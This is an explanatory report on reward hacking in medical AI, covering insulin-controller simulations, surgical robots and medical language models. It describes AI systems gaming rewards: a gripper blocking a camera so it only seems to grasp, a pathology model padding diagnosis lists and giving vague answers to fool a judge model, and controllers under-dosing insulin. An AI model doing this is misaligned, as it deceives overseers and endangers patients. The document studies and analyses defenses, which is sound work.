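Five of the nine rewards misaligned the policy. In four of those five, the policy's behaviour changed abruptly once the model passed a certain size. The clearest example is the reward for average speed. Smaller models let a self-driving car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger models stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway moved faster and the average speed rose, but the people on the ramp stayed stuck there.

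Pan and colleagues use the term *optimisation power* for the range of policies that training can search. Besides model size, they varied three sources of it. Longer training on one of the Riverraid rewards first raised the true score and then lowered it. Finer control over a car's acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true one. More testing for infection, which gave the pandemic policy better information, also slightly lowered its true score. An engineer would normally consider each change an improvement. In the care-management example, a better learner would merely have failed to help Helen, but in these simulations better learners often did more damage.

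The evidence is narrower for medicine, because Pan and colleagues report only the effect of model size for the glucose controller. They found no sudden shift for this controller, which is reassuring for anyone who hopes to notice a problem as it grows, but the result comes from one reward in one simulator.

### Is cheaper treatment the true objective?

In the glucose case, the reward was based on health risk, and Pan and colleagues took the expected cost of treatment as the true objective. That cost included $1,350 for each emergency visit caused by low glucose and $0.32 for each unit of insulin. Larger models lowered the risk further than smaller ones, but they used more insulin and their treatment cost more overall.

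At those prices, preventing one emergency visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units of insulin. If a larger model gave ten extra units a day (an invented figure), the added insulin would cost $1,168 a year, and the model would have to prevent nearly one visit a year to cover that cost.

This was arguably a failure. Some patients use less insulin than they need because of its price, and a patient who can't afford the better treatment may be worse off with a controller that doesn't account for cost. The designers left out cost, which matters to these patients, and the more capable model's dosing reflected it even less.

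But most patients and nearly all doctors would prefer the larger model. It lowered the risk of harm, which is what an insulin controller is for, and it counts as misaligned only because the researchers named cost as the true objective. Their cost measure is also a poor proxy for what a patient on a tight budget wants, since it leaves out the long-term illness that high glucose causes. The result is a weak example of harm to patients, though it does show that a more capable model optimizes its written objective while doing worse on one that nobody wrote down.

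### Reversing the roles

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, made the case much stronger by swapping the two objectives, so that health risk became the true reward and the proxy gave priority to the cost of treatment. They started from a *base policy* that imitated a conventional insulin controller, then trained it further in several ways. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used the same set-up in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* and gave the length of an episode as 5,760 steps, or 20 days. Dividing by that number of steps gives the last column.

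| Training | Health score, in thousands | Average per step |
|---|---|---|
| On health risk itself | −43.4 | −7.5 |
| On the cost-weighted proxy, with the best penalty for leaving the base policy's usual conditions | −47.6 | −8.3 |
| None (the base policy) | −72.6 | −12.6 |
| On the cost-weighted proxy, with the best penalty for changing doses | −73.4 | −12.7 |
| On the cost-weighted proxy alone | −599.0 | −104.0 |

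Training on the proxy alone made the health score about eight times worse than the base policy's. If the score uses the risk formula of Fox and colleagues, an average of −104 corresponds to a constant glucose level of nearly 600 mg/dL.

The prices that Pan and colleagues used may explain why the proxy fails so badly. Giving less insulin saves money on insulin and prevents the emergency visits that low glucose causes, while high glucose adds no cost under these prices. If the proxy counts costs this way, a policy that is optimized for it strongly enough will give hardly any insulin. This is another reason to doubt that cost was ever a true objective in the earlier experiment.

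The controller only doses one drug, so it is narrow by almost any definition. It has no access to money, other machines or its own off switch, and its failure doesn't require planning or a model of the future. Limiting a system to one task and one drug therefore isn't enough to prevent reward hacking. The controller still falls outside the strict definition of misalignment, which concerns agents with goals of their own.

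The researchers chose a bad proxy for the experiment on purpose, and they say they tuned the training mainly to make sure that reward hacking would occur when there was no penalty. The result therefore shows that a narrow controller can fail in this way, but it gives no estimate of how often one would.

### A definition and a guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking by comparison with the base policy. They write $R$ for the true reward, $\tilde R$ for the proxy, and $J(\pi,R)$ for the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns, with later steps counting for less. Their definition has two conditions. Under the base policy, the proxy must have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward. And the policy trained on the proxy must then do worse than the base policy:

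$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)$$

The correlation requirement excludes rewards that nobody would call a proxy, such as a reward for making patients ill, which would predictably produce terrible treatment. The comparison with the base policy excludes policies that are only mediocre. It also makes the verdict depend on the choice of base policy and true reward. In the earlier experiment by Pan and colleagues, the larger model could count as hacking its reward if the smaller model is the base and cost is the true reward, but not if health is the true reward.

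The definition leads to a guarantee, which the paper calls Theorem 5.1. It uses the *occupancy measure* $\mu_\pi$, the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in each combination of state and action, again with later steps counting for less. The $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence measures how far this has moved from the base policy's:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\bigl(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)\bigr)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}$$

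Suppose the base policy keeps glucose between 140 and 180 for 80% of the time and between 70 and 140 for the other 20%, and that policies differ only in this split. A policy that keeps glucose in the lower range for 40% of the time has a divergence of 0.04/0.8 + 0.04/0.2 = 0.25 from the base policy. One that keeps it there for 60% of the time has a divergence of 1.

Let $G$ be a policy's gain in true reward over the base policy, and $\tilde G$ its gain in the proxy, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The theorem covers any policy that stays within the states and actions that the base policy sometimes reaches:

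$$G\;\ge\;\frac{\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

The last term in the numerator is the most the policy could have gained by exploiting the part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward.

To prove this, we rescale both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy and subtract $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy with divergence $\chi^2$ can raise the remainder's mean by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any further gain in the proxy has to come from the true reward.

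Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the policy has raised the proxy by 0.5 standard deviations. Then $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is 0.6.

| Divergence | Last term | Guaranteed change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.8 = a gain of at least 0.25 |
| 0.69 | 0.6 × 0.83 = 0.5 | No loss |
| 1 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | (0.5 − 0.6) / 0.8 = −0.125, so no guarantee |

In the last row, the patient may still be better off, but the theorem can't rule out a loss. With a perfect correlation, the last term disappears, and there is no limit on how far the policy can move.

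In practice, the designers subtract a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward during training. The best policy trained this way scored −47.6, achieving 86% of the improvement that training directly on health would have brought, even though its reward still prioritized cost.

Choosing the size of the penalty is harder than it looks from the theorem, because the right size depends on the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and a designer can't calculate that without some measure of the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tried seven sizes and report the one with the best health score. Three of the seven did better than the base policy without further training. The weakest penalty, which scored −164.0, and the strongest, which scored −113.3, both did worse. A company that could measure health well enough to choose the penalty could put health in the reward and avoid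 much of the problem.

### How small changes in dose add up

A more obvious safeguard is to penalise the controller for choosing different doses from the base policy. Developers use a similar penalty to keep chatbots near their original behaviour during training. In the glucose simulator, the dosing penalty prevented the disaster but did not improve on the base policy, scoring −73.4 at best against the base policy's −72.6.

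A change too small to matter at one step can matter a great deal after hundreds of steps. Suppose each dose is slightly too low and leaves glucose 0.5 mg/dL higher than it would have been. Nobody would notice one such dose, since the sensor's errors are larger. But the controller gives 288 doses a day, so if nothing corrects the drift, a patient who starts at 120 mg/dL would be at 264 mg/dL a day later. (The numbers are invented, and a real body would respond less evenly.) A conventional controller would correct the drift by giving more insulin, but a policy rewarded for saving insulin has much less incentive to do so.

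Laidlaw and colleagues show the same pattern in their simulator, where a policy with nearly the same doses as the base policy produced glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They also prove that penalties on changes in action can't guarantee safety in general. Their counterexample includes a good state and a bad state, with no way back from the bad one. At each step in the good state, the base policy has a 1% chance of moving to the bad state, and the other policy has a 2% chance. The two policies are almost indistinguishable at any one step, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the good state's share of the time spent in these two states falls from a half to a third. The proxy assigns a higher reward to the bad state than to the good one, but it agrees with the true reward elsewhere, so it looks like a good proxy overall.

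This build-up disappears when a system makes one decision and stops. The policy then does not influence which patient or image it receives, and so does not influence the state it faces. It controls only the action, so a small change in its choice of actions is also a small change in its occupancy measure. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two kinds of penalty are identical in this case.

One-step systems can still hack a reward. The same experiments included a language model whose training treated each reply as a single step. Its true score fell from 16.37 to 9.16 when it optimized a flawed reward without a penalty. However, a one-step system can't drift into a bad state through a long series of individually harmless choices.

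For medical systems, the number of decisions may therefore matter more than the length of time they cover. Over 48 hours, the 2016 heparin policy made about eight decisions, while an insulin controller makes 576. The insulin controller doesn't give especially high weight to distant rewards either, since with a discount factor of 0.99 and five-minute steps, a reward one day ahead counts for only about 6% of its full value.

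### Spotting and repairing a bad reward

Pan and colleagues tested whether software could recognise a misaligned policy by comparing its actions with those of a trusted policy. They used the traffic and pandemic environments, not the glucose one. Each detector they tried had an AUC below 0.6 on at least one task. The detectors compared actions step by step, so they may have missed the same kind of problem that the penalty on doses missed.

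Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to repair the reward instead. Their method trains a policy on the flawed reward and checks whether a person would prefer its results or those of a reference policy. It then learns a correction to add to the reward and repeats the process. In the glucose simulator, the method did better than the alternatives they tested, including learning a new reward from scratch.

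But when they trained a policy on the repaired glucose reward for longer than the repair process had, its health results got worse again. This didn't happen with the repaired traffic and pandemic rewards. The correction had apparently removed the faults that appeared in shorter training and left others. They also simulated the preferences from the true reward, because asking experts for so many judgements would have cost too much. Real doctors might disagree with one another or overlook a slow drift.

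### The systems that patients use

Insulin controllers are already in wide use. They combine a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump and a control program that adjusts the dose every five to ten minutes. *Closed-loop therapy* (Royston, Hovorka and Boughton, 2025) describes six approved systems in clinical use, and *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) identifies the control method behind most of them.

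*Proportional-integral-derivative* (PID) control calculates the dose from the gap $e$ between the measured glucose and the target:

$$\text{dose rate}=K_P\,e+K_I\int e\,dt+K_D\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

The three terms cover the current gap between glucose and its target, the gap's total over time, and how fast it is changing. The method is easy to understand, but *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (2026) notes that it can respond only after glucose has moved away from the target, so it reacts slowly to meals.

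*Model predictive control* (MPC) uses a mathematical model of how insulin and food affect glucose. *From algorithm to alarm* (2026) explains that MPC calculates the insulin rate that minimises the difference between predicted and desired glucose, usually over the next 30 to 60 minutes. A third method, fuzzy logic, turns rules like those a clinician might use into doses.

| System | Control method | Time in range in everyday use | Time below range |
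|---|---|---|---|
| CamAPS FX | MPC | 73% | 2.3% |
| DBLG1 | MPC | 72% | 0.9% |
| MiniMed 780G | PID | 72% | 2% |
| Omnipod 5 (adults) | MPC | 66% | 0.9% |
| Control-IQ | MPC | 74% | About 1% |
| iLet | Its own adaptive method | No published figures by early 2025 | No published figures by early 2025 |

The range is 70 to 180 mg/dL. The rows don't show which system is best, because the systems' users differed in age, health and previous treatment.

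Galeano and colleagues report glucose targets from 87 to 180 mg/dL across these systems, some fixed and some adjustable. The default target in CamAPS FX is 104 mg/dL. Most systems add fixed safety rules to the prediction. Fox and colleagues note that PID controllers without such modifications can give too much insulin. Users of the approved systems still have to announce their meals, and all except iLet users also have to estimate the carbohydrate in them.

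Royston and colleagues report that adults using automatic insulin dosing in randomised trials spent 9 to 18 percentage points more of their time in range than people on the comparison treatment, or roughly two to four extra hours a day, with no significant increase in low glucose. In one of these trials, which lasted six months and included 168 people aged 14 to 71, the gain was 11 points. Galeano and colleagues also cite an analysis of 12 trials in which the average gain was 10.66 points, with no significant increase in severe low glucose or in diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin.

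### Why these systems haven't failed in the same way

If a commercial controller had the fault that Laidlaw and colleagues produced, the fault would have been obvious in these trials. Patients short of insulin would have spent less time in range, not more, and some would have developed ketoacidosis.

The main reason for the difference is probably the objective. PID and MPC controllers aim for a glucose level, which is close to what patients want, and their calculations leave out the price of insulin. The control method itself offers less protection than one might think, since MPC also searches for the doses that score best. If its designers added a large enough penalty for the cost of insulin, it would also give less. Planning only an hour ahead might make this worse, because the calculation would include the saving but miss much of the later rise in glucose.

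An insulin system also has little time between readings to exploit. Its sensor takes a reading every five minutes, whereas the imagined heparin pump exploited the hours between tests.

The search for a policy is also much smaller. A PID controller has three main numbers to set, and engineers can work out what each one does, whereas a neural network has thousands or millions. Several commercial systems adapt to the user, but they do so by adjusting settings such as insulin sensitivity within a structure that people designed. These systems have low optimisation power, in Pan and colleagues' terms.

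A maximum dose guards against overdoses, including the kind that would have ended an episode early under Fox and colleagues' first reward. It would not have helped with Laidlaw and colleagues' controller, which gave too little insulin. A cap on each dose also needs to be combined with a limit on the total, because a controller that acts every five minutes could give twelve meal-sized doses in an hour.

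The problems in everyday use are more ordinary. *The CRUMB study* (2026) lists missed mealtime doses and wrong carbohydrate estimates among the most common. Royston and colleagues report that up to half of adolescents skip or delay doses for meals or snacks. In these cases the controller has a reasonable target but lacks information, so better sensors and faster insulin would help, but they wouldn't correct a controller that aimed to save money.

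All this is good evidence about the systems on sale but weak evidence about controllers trained on a reward, which few patients have used. Such controllers may be coming. *Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes* (2025) describes a system for type 2 diabetes that was trained to adjust insulin by reinforcement learning on a model of the patient, and reports that it did better than standard clinical methods.

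A company developing an automatic insulin system would be tempted to reward time in range, because trials judge these systems by it. Fox and colleagues tried that reward and preferred their risk formula, which led to less low glucose. Time in range doesn't measure how far glucose is outside the range. Two patients who each spend 30% of the day above range get the same score, even if one is at 190 during those hours and the other is at 400, while the risk formula scores those levels 5 and 56. Once glucose has left the range and can't return soon, a policy rewarded for time in range has no incentive to limit how far it goes.

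### What the simulations leave out

The simulations can't show how likely a company is to choose a reward as bad as the cost-weighted one. That seems unlikely for an insulin pump, because the harm would be obvious within days. But a sensible team chose cost as the target for the care-management score, and the loophole in Fox and colleagues' reward arose from an honest attempt to measure health.

They also provide little evidence about mild failures. A controller that drives glucose to 600 would fail its first test on a person, but one that kept an elderly patient's glucose slightly too low every night might pass, particularly if the trials had few such patients. Galeano and colleagues report that trials often left out frail people and those with several other illnesses, and that people over 65 remain underrepresented.

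The virtual patients are also simpler than real ones. In the version by Fox and colleagues, most of the unpredictability comes from meals and sensor errors, whereas exercise, illness and stress also affect a real person's glucose. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that the standard tests give the program direct, continuous control of background insulin. Outside automated pumps, doctors prescribe the background rate and change it infrequently, and patients may ignore advice. Patients would prevent some failures by refusing bad doses, but would cause others by following good advice inconsistently.

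A policy can also exploit errors in the simulator. Some of the Riverraid policies that Pan and colleagues trained used a bug to freeze their plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting and collect a high reward. An error in a simulated pancreas or gut would be harder to recognise than a motionless plane. If a controller learned to rely on such an error, tests in that simulator would not reveal it, and the problem would first appear in a patient.

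## Surgical robots and other medical robots

The insulin controller in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations could only change the dose, yet a bad reward still made it dangerous. A surgical robot has a much larger action space, so a bad reward could cause harm in many more ways. But most surgical robots have no reward to exploit because a surgeon steers them. One of the robots that have come closest to operating alone learned by copying people rather than from a reward.

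### Levels of surgical autonomy

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots, by analogy with the levels for self-driving cars.

| Level | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | The surgeon makes every movement and the robot reproduces it. | A steered robot that only scales down hand movements |
| 1: robot assistance | The surgeon stays in continuous control, with some guidance or support from the robot. | A steered robot that also resists entering a marked area |
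| 2: task autonomy | The surgeon defines a task and the robot carries it out. | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| 3: conditional autonomy | The robot works out a plan and the surgeon approves it or picks another. | TSolution One, which cuts bone for joint replacements |
| 4: high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision. | None in clinical use |
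| 5: full autonomy | The robot performs the whole operation. | None in clinical use |

*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 86% were at Level 1 and only three were at Level 3, which take prostate biopsies, cut bone and transplant hair. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at Level 0. The disagreement seems to be mostly about labels, since a robot that filters out a surgeon's hand tremor could count as an assistant (Level 1) or a plain tool (Level 0). According to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), almost a quarter of operations in the United States use robots, and a surgeon controls every movement those robots make.

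Regulators expect this to change. The FDA issued draft guidance on surgical robots in September 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*) and scheduled a workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots for early December.

The levels describe who makes the decisions, not how engineers made the software. AquaBeam follows a plan that the surgeon has drawn up, and it didn't need trial-and-error training to do so. A Level 2 or 3 robot may therefore have no learned policy that could exploit a flawed reward, while a Level 1 camera holder trained on such a reward could exploit it.

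### Learning by copying

In *imitation learning*, people operate the robot while a computer records what the cameras show, $s_t$, and how the operator moves the instruments, $a_t$. Training then adjusts the policy $\pi$ to lower the average of

$$\lVert \pi(s_t)-a_t\rVert^2$$

over the recordings. This loss measures how closely the robot's movements match the operator's. It doesn't measure how the operation turns out, so there is no score for a good result that the robot could earn in some other way.

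If the people in the recordings often grip tissue too hard, a robot that copies them will too. A small slip can also put the instruments somewhere the operators never had them. The robot has no example to follow there, so its next movement is likely to be worse and may take it even further from the recorded situations.

Suppose each movement has a 0.1% chance of a slip like this, and the robot never recovers. Over 100 movements, it will spend an average of about 5 of them lost. Over 200 movements, it will spend about 19 of them lost, roughly four times as many, because it has more chances to slip and more time to stay lost afterwards.

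Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, dealt with drift by recording recoveries from mistakes as well as good work. Their system controls a da Vinci, a widely used robot that surgeons normally steer, and performs part of a gallbladder removal. In 17 steps, it clips the duct and the artery attached to the gallbladder and then cuts them.

The system has two models. The first, a planner, takes the five latest images from the endoscope (the camera inside the body) every three seconds and produces the next step in ordinary words, such as "grab gallbladder". It also produces a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right, and a flag for whether the correction is needed. The second model turns whichever instruction applies into about two seconds of movement. The training data was about 17 hours of recordings from 34 sets of pig tissue, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*,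 an account of the work. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) explains that in some of these recordings the operators deliberately caused failures, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover.

The team tested the robot on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, none of which had been used in its training. It completed every step on all eight without anyone correcting it, though people loaded the clips and changed the tools. It was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon.

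The robot made mistakes but corrected them itself. In one case, the clip applier reached for both tubes at once, and the planner redirected it to one. The planner chose the right corrective instruction from 18 kinds of movement only 70% of the time, which may have been enough because it could try again three seconds later. These were errors of skill, in which the robot attempted the right task but missed.

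Eight successes are encouraging but don't establish a low failure rate. A robot that failed three times in ten would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The tests also used tissue outside the body, which doesn't bleed or move with a patient's breathing. The robot still performed well when the team added red dye to imitate blood, a condition absent from its training.

Later work has moved towards assisting surgeons in more realistic conditions. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested general-purpose imitation policies on suture following, in which an assistant holds the thread while the surgeon stitches, and judged this kind of help feasible. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that controlled the camera throughout complete soft-tissue operations on living subjects. Compared with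 a human assistant, it gave a consistently better view and was associated with a lower workload. A badly aimed camera can still endanger a patient, but it can't cut anything, and the surgeon can see at once that the view is wrong.

### Learning by reward

A robot trained by reinforcement learning can find a technique that no surgeon has demonstrated, but it can also find a way to score well without completing the task.

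*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the best-known example in robotics, from a 2017 project by Christiano and colleagues. The researchers wanted to train a robot to grasp objects using human judgement instead of a formula for the reward. A person watched two short video clips at a time and picked the one that came closer to the goal. A program learned from these choices to predict what people would prefer, and its predictions became the robot's reward. But the video showed the scene from only one angle, and the robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding it. Training favoured positions that happened to look like a grasp because they won more comparisons, so the robot needed no intention to deceive. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

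This complicates any plan to train a surgical robot on surgeons' ratings of videos instead of a hand-written reward. An endoscope also shows an operation from only one position at a time, so a stitch can look secure in the video but be too shallow to hold.

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems, several of which involve bodies or physical devices.

| Case | What earned the reward | What training produced | Where | What exposed it |
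|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | A person's judgement that the robot was holding the object | A gripper that blocked the camera's view | Almost certainly in simulation, like the project's other robots | The researchers don't explain how they noticed |
| Hide-and-seek | Staying hidden, or finding those who hid | Seekers that "surfed" on boxes, and hiders that pushed ramps out through the walls | Simulation | The agents' visible behaviour |
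| Walking humanoid | Finding new ways to move, compared by how long each foot touched the ground | A robot that fell over and glided along on its hips | Simulation | A foot-contact time near zero, which the team had thought impossible |
| Adjustable joints | For a program that changed the resistance of two robots' joints, the difference between the robots' scores | A program that seemed to recognise the robots, hamper one and help the other | Simulation | Training that failed to work |
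| Electronic oscillator | A steady signal at 25,000 cycles a second | A circuit that picked up radio waves from nearby computers | Hardware | An oscilloscope |

The humanoid is a doubtful case of reward hacking, because its designers had asked for unusual ways of moving and had removed the rule that ended a trial when the robot fell. The oscillator is a much clearer case. An evolutionary program rearranged real electronic parts and kept the circuits that scored best, but it measured each signal for only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles. The radio waves were steady enough for that long, but an oscilloscope showed the output's frequency fluctuating rapidly. The imagined heparin pump also exploited a brief measurement that missed everything happening outside it.

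Dharna and colleagues chose their cases for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often robots fail in these ways. It does show two ways to get a high score, which have different implications for surgery. The hide-and-seek agents used errors in the simulator's physics. Surfing on a box wouldn't work in a real room, so a robot that had learned it would fail there, and a laboratory test would reveal the problem. The gripper exploited the reward, and its trick would work as well with a real arm and a real camera.

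Surgical policies often perform differently on a physical robot than in a simulator. Shahid and colleagues found seven studies that tested surgical tasks in both settings. Success rates on the real robot ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in simulation to 50 points lower. Inaccurate physics in the simulator could explain such a drop without any reward hacking, so these figures aren't evidence of it.

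Shahid and colleagues call reward hacking a persistent weakness of reinforcement learning in surgery, but they found no report, up to March 2026, of a robot trained this way operating on its own inside a living person. So in the work they reviewed, a surgical robot could have exploited its reward only in a simulator, in a laboratory or on an animal. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or tests designed around regulators' requirements. In most of them, little besides the researchers' own attention would have protected against a bad reward.

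### Stitches that are too tight

Suturing is a common task in this research. *SurgicAI* (2024), for example, is a simulation platform that divides suturing into smaller tasks and trains agents by both reward and imitation. To see how a plausible reward could go wrong, suppose engineers train a robot to close a cut and score it on speed and on how well the edges meet:

$$R=100-100\,g-0.1\,t$$

Here $g$ is the average gap between the edges in millimetres and $t$ is the time in seconds. (The formula and all the numbers in this example are invented.) The last column of the table adds a penalty for tension, explained below.

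| Stitches | Force on each | Gap | Time | Original reward | With a tension penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, as a surgeon would place them | 1 newton | 0.2 mm | 300 s | 50 | 50 |
| 5, pulled very tight | 4 newtons | 0.1 mm | 150 s | 75 | −175 |
| 7, pulled to the limit | 1.5 newtons | 0.2 mm | 210 s | 59 | 59 |

Both parts of the original reward favour pulling hard, because a tight stitch closes the gap better and lets the robot use fewer stitches. The five tight stitches score highest and look the neatest on camera, but they also squeeze the small blood vessels at the edges of the wound. The tissue may die or tear several days later, long after the reward has been calculated. Even with perfect vision and perfectly accurate arms, the robot would place the same harmful stitches, only more precisely. If the simulator didn't model blood supply, training and testing in it wouldn't reveal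 the harm.

Engineers who noticed the problem could subtract 20 points for every newton above 1.5 on each stitch. The five tight stitches would then score −175, and the best choice in the table would be seven stitches at exactly 1.5 newtons. That is fine if 1.5 newtons stays safe until the wound heals, but wounds swell after surgery, so a stitch at the limit in the operating room may be over it the next day. The surgeon's ten looser stitches leave room for swelling but score nine points less.

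A robot that copied surgeons would probably leave that margin without measuring tension, because it would place about as many stitches as they do and pull them about as far. It would be less safe on tissue much stiffer than the tissue in its recordings, because the same pull would produce more tension. Kim and colleagues used recordings of images and arm movements, which wouldn't show that difference directly.

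The reward for a non-surgical robot can also leave out something important. For example, a powered leg brace that helps people relearn to walk after a stroke might be rewarded for how closely the leg follows a normal stride. The brace could score perfectly by moving the leg itself while the patient makes no effort and so gets little useful practice. Rewarding the patient's muscle activity as well would help, but the brace could then raise its score by making each step needlessly hard.

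### Injuries linked to AI-assisted devices

Robots trained by reward have not yet operated alone on patients, but other kinds of AI are already used during surgery. In February 2026, a Reuters investigation of these systems, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), found that regulators were receiving a growing number of claims of injuries as manufacturers added AI to their products.

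One of its main examples is TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. Its maker Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI to the software. According to the news site Babel's summary of the investigation, TruDi had by then been on sale for three years, and the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the change, the number of reports rose to about 100. Even spread over five years, that would be 20 a year, compared with fewer than three a year before.

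The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the AI caused the injuries. A report to the FDA is a claim that something went wrong, and it doesn't establish why. The figures are counts of reports, not rates per operation, so they may have risen because surgeons used TruDi in many more operations after 2021. Publicity about the AI could also have made people more likely to report problems.

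Identifying the kind of failure involved in each injury would also take more information. Suppose an autonomous robot damages an artery. If its software located the artery four millimetres from its true position, the error was in perception. If the software had the right position but a worn cable let the arm slip, the fault was mechanical. If the position was right and the arm moved exactly as commanded, but the robot cut close to the artery because its reward counted only speed, the objective was at fault. Better cameras would prevent the first injury and better maintenance the second, but neither would prevent the third.

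TruDi guides the surgeon but doesn't move the instruments, so it couldn't have caused an injury by pursuing a reward during an operation. If its AI contributed to an injury, it most likely did so by giving the surgeon wrong information, which is an error of perception. The published figures contain no evidence of reward hacking.

An error of perception can still result from a badly chosen objective, as it can when developers train a skin-lesion classifier for plain accuracy. If a company trained a navigation program to minimise its average error in locating instruments, a three-millimetre error next to the carotid artery would count the same as one in an empty sinus. An investigator would have to examine the loss function to find the cause, because an injury report would show only that an instrument was in the wrong place.

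## Medical language models: narrow use, general construction

Engineers design an insulin controller or a surgical robot for its job from the start. A medical chatbot usually begins as a general language model, which can write about nearly anything. Its developers then train it further on medical material and offer it for one purpose, such as suggesting diagnoses or interviewing patients.

### What medical training adds to a general model

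Training usually has three stages. In *pretraining*, the model processes enormous amounts of text and learns to predict the next word. Predicting well requires a lot of medical knowledge and a grasp of how different people write or speak, including careful doctors, quacks and villains in novels. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train the model to imitate examples of good replies. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own replies and a scoring system assigns each one a reward.

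Two recent systems show how much the later stages contribute. *Doctor-R1* (Lai, Liu et al., 2025) describes a model that interviews patients before diagnosing them. *QuarkMedSearch* (Lin, Liang et al., 2026) describes an Alibaba agent that answers difficult medical questions by searching the web. Each team started with a general model that could already hold a conversation or run a search.

| Score out of 100 | Doctor-R1, on health conversations | QuarkMedSearch, on medical search questions |
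|---|---|---|
| General model | 25.1 | 40.7 |
| After supervised medical training | 29.5 | 52.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 36.3 | 55.7 |

In both cases the general model reached about 70% of the final score before the team's medical training began.

Medical training doesn't remove the general abilities. Lin and colleagues mixed general material into the training to preserve them, and their agent's score rose from 45.4 to 57.6 on a Chinese test of finding obscure, mostly non-medical facts online. Even without such a mixture, fine-tuning changes a model's parameters only as far as this improves its score on the training examples. Training on medical cases doesn't penalise a model for being able to write a tax return or a computer virus, so those abilities mostly stay. Developers can also train the model to refuse requests outside medicine, but it then learns to refuse without losing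 the underlying ability.

A hospital that labels such a model "for discharge letters only" therefore limits what its staff should ask of it, but the model can still do other tasks. An insulin controller needs no such label because it cannot produce text.

### Rewards that medical models have exploited

A formula can score a glucose reading, but a diagnosis written in words is harder to score because "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same answer, while "chest problem" is too vague to be useful. Developers often use a second language model as a judge, and its rating then serves as the proxy.

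Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a model on 959 pathology cases. The model receives a patient's history and a description of the tissue under the microscope, lists up to ten possible diagnoses, and requests further tests. A judge model then checks whether the list includes the true diagnosis. The model being trained exploited this check by adding rare diseases to its list in every case and by giving diagnoses so vague that the judge accepted them as matches for many diseases.

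The simplest reward shows why including rare diseases raised the score. Suppose a list earns 1 point if it contains the true diagnosis and 0 if not, and that a rare tumour is the answer in one training case out of 100. Adding that tumour to every list gains one point per 100 cases and never lowers the score. When Hua and colleagues tried a reward like this, the lists averaged 9.56 diagnoses, close to the limit of ten.

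Their main reward depends on the order of the list. If the true diagnosis is in place $i$ on a list of $n$, it earns

$$\frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{-j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is 0.8 for these first lists. A true diagnosis in first place earns 1 if it stands alone, 0.78 on a list of two and 0.71 on a list of ten. In tenth place it earns about 0.00001. Padding the end of a list therefore no longer pays, though it also costs so little that training puts hardly any pressure on the model to stop. With the full method, which uses a higher $\tau$ once test results are available, the first lists averaged 7.39 diagnoses.

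The team gave the judge two more checks aimed at the two exploits. If a list contains something that plainly contradicts the case, such as testicular cancer when the patient has ovarian cancer, the whole list counts as a miss and loses a further 0.3 points. The check for vagueness compares answers with the similar diseases that the original doctors ruled out. "Malignant tumour" would match both the true diagnosis and most of those diseases, so the judge rejects it.

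The second check has a gap, because only 384 of the 959 training cases came with a list of rejected diagnoses. One of the team's examples suggests that some vagueness remained. A 96-year-old woman had a growth on her eyelid that was Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer of the cells that line blood vessels. Eight of the ten entries on the trained model's first list began with "metastatic", including plain "metastatic tumor", and Kaposi sarcoma wasn't on the list. The model reached a precise diagnosis once it had test results.

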